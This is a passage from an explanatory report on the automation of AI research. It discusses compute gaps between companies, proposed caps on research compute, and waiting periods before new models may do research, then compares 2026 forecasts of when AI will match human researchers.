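Automation would make a shortage of chips a much bigger disadvantage. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Suppose two companies each had only one of these sites, and their human staff were equally good. With equal weights on compute and staff, the smaller company would have √0.07, or about 26%, of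 the larger one's research input, but only 7% if AI did the research.

The comparison covers single sites, but a company can use several. The 7% could also fall further, because the company with more research input improves its algorithms faster and can then run more AI researchers on each chip. If the gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the same published idea gives a larger gain to the company with the larger training run.

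Unlike chips, however, ideas spread between companies. A company that copies a good method doesn't have to run the experiments needed to find it, including the failed ones. This favours companies that are behind, provided that the leading ones publish or staff move between firms. Keeping methods secret would become more valuable if compute made up most of the cost of a discovery.

### Slowing research through its compute

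If AI research depends on chips, a government could slow it by limiting the chips that companies use for research. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, favours such caps in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. If thinking and compute count equally towards research input, halving a company's research compute would cut that input by 29% while people did the thinking, and by 50% once AI did it, because the AI would run on the same compute. A cap would therefore slow research more as companies automated it.

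A cap on research compute would also be hard to enforce. The same chip can answer customers' questions or run an AI researcher, so an inspector would need to know what each job was for, and a company could try to pass off an experiment as routine product work. The cap would also be less effective if algorithms improved quickly without more compute, because each permitted chip would do more research every month.

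The alternative is to limit which models may do research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, calls for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities. A qualified agency could extend the waiting period substantially.

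Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. The company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart.

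Lifland's group used its own forecasting model to estimate how much each measure would slow progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days before each new model does research | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days before each new model does research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures are medians of wide ranges. They assume that the waits apply throughout the acceleration, and that the longer wait applies to every small improvement in a model from January 2027. A real law would probably cover fewer models. For the six-week pretraining delay, the same forecasting model gives a median of only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

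The pretraining delay has so little effect because research continues during it. Anthropic's researchers can use the six weeks to find better methods, which the next model starts from. A waiting period slows the researchers themselves. If a new model doubled the output of AI researchers, using the old one for 75 days would set research back about 22 days under the equal-weights formula. If experiments were the main bottleneck, the better model would add less, so waiting for it would delay research less and a cap on compute would slow research more.

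To enforce a waiting period, someone would have to check which model is doing the work. Amodei also proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and they could inspect records of which models its researchers used. It would still be difficult to decide when a model is significantly more capable, especially if a company released many small upgrades.

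Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip-control bills that Amodei supports as part of his answer to competition from China. If compute sets the pace, keeping chips from a rival lets the leading country go slowly for longer.

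Lifland doubts this would be enough. He thinks making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and wants the United States to pause research while it seeks an international agreement. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not say whether those tools should limit chips, models or both.

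## Forecasts of when AI will match human researchers

Waiting periods and compute caps are meant to take effect before AI can do research without people, so their value depends on how soon that happens. Forecasts made in 2026 range from early 2027 to late 2032, partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones.

### What the forecasts put a date on

The nearest milestone is the automated coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts a superhuman AI researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

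Both definitions compare AI working alone with people working alone. A company could therefore reach either milestone and still keep its staff, because people and AI together might do better than AI alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a stricter standard in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He forecasts research with no human involvement, done by an AI that could plausibly build its own successor.

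METR instead forecasts when AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development. Small changes in the remaining fraction have a large effect on output. If every project needs a fixed mix of tasks and people do only what AI cannot, the same staff can finish 100 times as many projects when 99% of the work is automated and 1,000 times as many when 99.9% is.

The most distant milestone is AI that beats the top human experts at virtually every task. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but gave a 35–65% chance that this broader kind of AI would arrive before 2028.

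A forecast date can also be a median or a most likely year, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues caused this confusion with their scenario *AI 2027* (2025), and later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later.

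### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The result depends on the starting horizon, the doubling time and the horizon that counts as automation. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and treats a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Horizon that counts as automation | If horizons double every 3.6 months | If they double every 7 months |
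|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten working years | September 2029 | June 2032 |

Choosing a different horizon moves the forecast date by two years or more, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call this a huge weakness, and doubt that any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. An engineer who has spent years on a company's code does not do one long task with a clear end.

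Forecasts also depend on how reliable the AI must be. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length two doublings later, which is about seven months at the current pace. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that users need the higher reliability when success is hard to verify or failure has serious consequences. Both conditions are common in research.

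Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon's doubling time will shrink. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one takes 5% less time than the last, all future doublings fit into six years, so the horizon becomes infinite in late 2032. If each takes 10% less, that happens in late 2029. The data points are too few and noisy to distinguish 5% from 10%.

### Extending uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore adopted coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies, as its preferred measure for forecasting when an automated coder will arrive. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the group estimates how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, then extends that trend to the level expected of an automated coder. It also tried a version that uses AI companies' revenue.

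Anthropic's figures for its own staff show how the uplift method works. The median estimate of uplift was about 4 in March 2026, and informal reports put it at about 12 in early November. The amount above 1 rose from 3 to 11, doubling about every four months. At that rate, uplift would reach 100 in late 2027 and 1,000 in early 2029.

The result again depends on an unmeasured threshold, and here the inputs are people's guesses about their own speed. An error in those guesses need not invalidate the forecast if it stayed constant over time. But the March and November figures came from different kinds of report, so even the trend between them is uncertain.

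### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* with his co-authors in April 2025. The scenario depicts AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that helped write the scenario's timelines forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought.

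The group's dates then moved later. When it released a new model around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029. Lifland's was early 2032, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). By April 2026 the dates had moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median in mid-2028 and Lifland's in mid-2030.

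In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, the whole group's medians fell between May and November 2027. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason for the change was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In every version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

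They made the November forecast in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress until AI has the research taste required | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
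| Keep only the runs of the August model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four methods project a trend and ignore any acceleration from automation beyond what the trend already contains. Their agreement on late 2027 or 2028 is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw heavily on one company's recent history. If that company has had an unusually good year, all four forecasts will be too early.

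The last method does allow for further acceleration. The August model simulates many futures under different assumptions about, for example, how fast ideas get harder to find. Lifland and colleagues discarded every future in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate, and took the median of the rest. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median date was later because the remaining futures had slower growth.

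Filtering works well when a model is roughly right and only its settings are uncertain. But if an observation falls among the most extreme 4% of a model's predictions, the model may be wrong, and the few simulated futures that remain may match the observation for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. In the typical remaining future, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with TASTE, where even the best model matched experts' choices less often than people did, though TASTE is a small test of opinions and cannot refute the forecast.

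Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days also depends on how the group models progress. The effect is that small only if the delayed model later makes up nearly all the lost time. If the next research advances instead need a model that only the delayed run can produce, the postponement would be much closer to six weeks.

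### Steady progress or compounding progress

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gives a much later date. It simplifies the AI Futures Project's model and uses deliberately conservative assumptions. If compute and algorithms keep improving at the rates seen when it was published, its median date for more than 99% automation of AI R&D is late 2032.

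Even with that date, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of the simulations, although the model leaves out the full automation of coding and the superhuman research taste that drive the AI Futures Project's results. The forecast also predates METR's investigation at Anthropic. If the pace has risen permanently since early 2026, a model that starts from the pace at that time will give too late a date.

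Much of the disagreement among the autumn forecasts is about what happens after the doubling in the pace of progress. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that suggests AI could surpass people in every cognitive domain as early as 2028 or 2029, even if the doubling was a one-time jump and progress stays at twice the old pace.

Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. A simple case shows why. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace, and its speed doubles again each time it covers what used to be a year's worth. The first year's worth of progress takes six months, the next three months and the one after that six weeks, and the whole series adds up to one year.

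METR's finding does not show that the speed will keep doubling, and the growth models are consistent with either outcome. Todd's extrapolation assumes only that Anthropic's present pace will last, which is a weaker assumption but still uncertain with so few months of data.

### Forecasts from overall judgement

Other forecasters weigh the evidence informally and give a probability. In May 2026, Clark put the chance of research without people by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave 30% for 2027 and based his case mainly on benchmark trends. If the probability rises evenly through 2028, his median falls around September 2028.

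In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raises his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, which still puts his median after 2028. He warns that his guesses are unstable.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast more sharply. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

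Several of these revisions followed METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects forecasts that people changed in response to it, alongside the views of many sceptics. These changes are not independent evidence, because they respond to the same report, and they are weaker evidence still because Anthropic has redacted most of what that report relies on.

### What the companies are aiming for

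OpenAI set itself two targets: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while the researcher would also choose its own questions. OpenAI says it met the first target, but according to The Gentle Light, its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it may miss the second.

Meeting the first target is weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the second. In the contests with human experts, models were already good at well-defined tasks and did worst where they had to decide what was worth studying. OpenAI also judges its own success, and nobody outside the company can check how often the intern's work is good enough to use.

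Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI" could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, but says the prediction should be more precise and is unlikely to come true. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its successors without human intervention, though it "may be capable of it in the near future."

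Company targets are a different kind of evidence from forecasts. A company can devote more chips to meeting a target or choose a lenient test for it, and an ambitious date helps attract investors and staff. But the company's leaders also see unreleased models that outside forecasters do not.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have mostly expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous two years with events:

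| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI first solves a famous open mathematical problem around 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 (Todd, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| The 80% time horizon reaches 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most members of a forecasting panel) | April 2026 |
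| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd found that company leaders were a little too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

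Todd attributes his forecasting errors partly to the acceleration of 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. Anyone forecasting from METR's finding now faces the same choice. The faster trend lasted that time, but one case is weak evidence that it will happen again.

Forecasts made in 2026 have also quickly become outdated. Cotra published predictions for the year on 14 January. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her predictions for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If the true factor is 1.7, the gain was two to five times as large as he expected.

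In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 become 32, so the events it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The median over individual predictions was higher, at 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo think it is better to average within each category first.

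That average also hides large differences between categories. Second Thoughts, a sceptical newsletter, pointed out that the uplift from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the overall grade considerably. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. By November uplift no longer seemed to lag either. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

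Uplift probably grew very fast in 2026, but part of that swing is due to a change in how people measured it. The early grade drew on public information about how much AI helped programmers, while the November figure comes from METR's inference about a whole company.

The forecasts that underestimated progress were mostly about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, so not every forecast should be moved earlier. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. Fully automated research requires some abilities that benchmarks measure well and others that they measure badly, so the record of past forecasts is only a partial guide to when it will arrive.

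### Whether judgement follows the trend

Sceptics argue that forecasts extrapolate progress on tasks a program can check, while research depends on judgement that no program can score. Karpathy made a blunt version of this case in October 2025. He named "actually making it work" as the bottleneck when explaining why he expected agents to take much longer than *AI 2027* forecast.

Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an even chance of completing programming tasks that take people years or even decades, provided that the results were easy to check and the task needed little originality. But he gave less than a 30% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. On this view, AI could become able to complete extremely long tasks with easily checked results and still be unable to run a research programme.

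The AI Futures Project infers research taste from the overall rate of AI progress, and its forecast is mid-2027. Direct measurements of judgement give some support to a later date. Jaffe and Sherburn's trend for predicting the results of experiments, a large part of research taste, does not near its limit until late 2030.

One reply is that AI research needs less of this judgement than sceptics suppose. *AI R&D Automation*, a summary of Clark's essay, says he considers the work 99% perspiration, such as scaling up data and compute, fixing what breaks and trying different settings. Radical inventions like the transformer are rare. Linch argues that METR's finding supports this view. Models that cannot run a medium-sized internet business are apparently speeding up AI research a great deal, so the research must be more like mathematics than entrepreneurship.

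The speed-up is good evidence that AI can do much of the work, but it doesn't show whether AI can do the rest. If AI took over nine tenths of a researcher's former work and left people the tenth that needs judgement, each researcher would get ten times as much done, which is the speed-up Cotra estimates for Anthropic. Models with no research taste could therefore produce a tenfold speed-up, as long as people supplied the taste.

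If so, uplift could stall near its present level, and the forecasts that extrapolate it would give dates that are too early. If uplift instead climbs well past ten, AI must be taking over some of the judgement too, or making judgement less necessary by testing more ideas.

### The forecasts side by side

| Who | Date made | Milestone | Median or probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence | 2027 as the most likely year, with later medians | Scenario informed by trends and wargames |
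| METR | February 2026 | More than 99% of AI research automated | Late 2032 | Simple growth model with conservative assumptions |
| Kokotajlo, for the AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Growth model tied to time horizons |
| Lifland, reported by AI Productivity | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | The same growth model with his own settings |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | Overall judgement |
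| Clark | May 2026 | Research with no human involvement | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | Benchmark trends and other public data |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Growth model tied to uplift |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds | Naive extrapolation from METR's finding |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | May to November 2027 | Several trends and a filtered growth model |
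| Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years | Overall judgement |
| Todd, cited by Linch | By November 2026 | AI better than people in every cognitive domain | As early as 2028 or 2029 | Extrapolation at a steady, faster pace |
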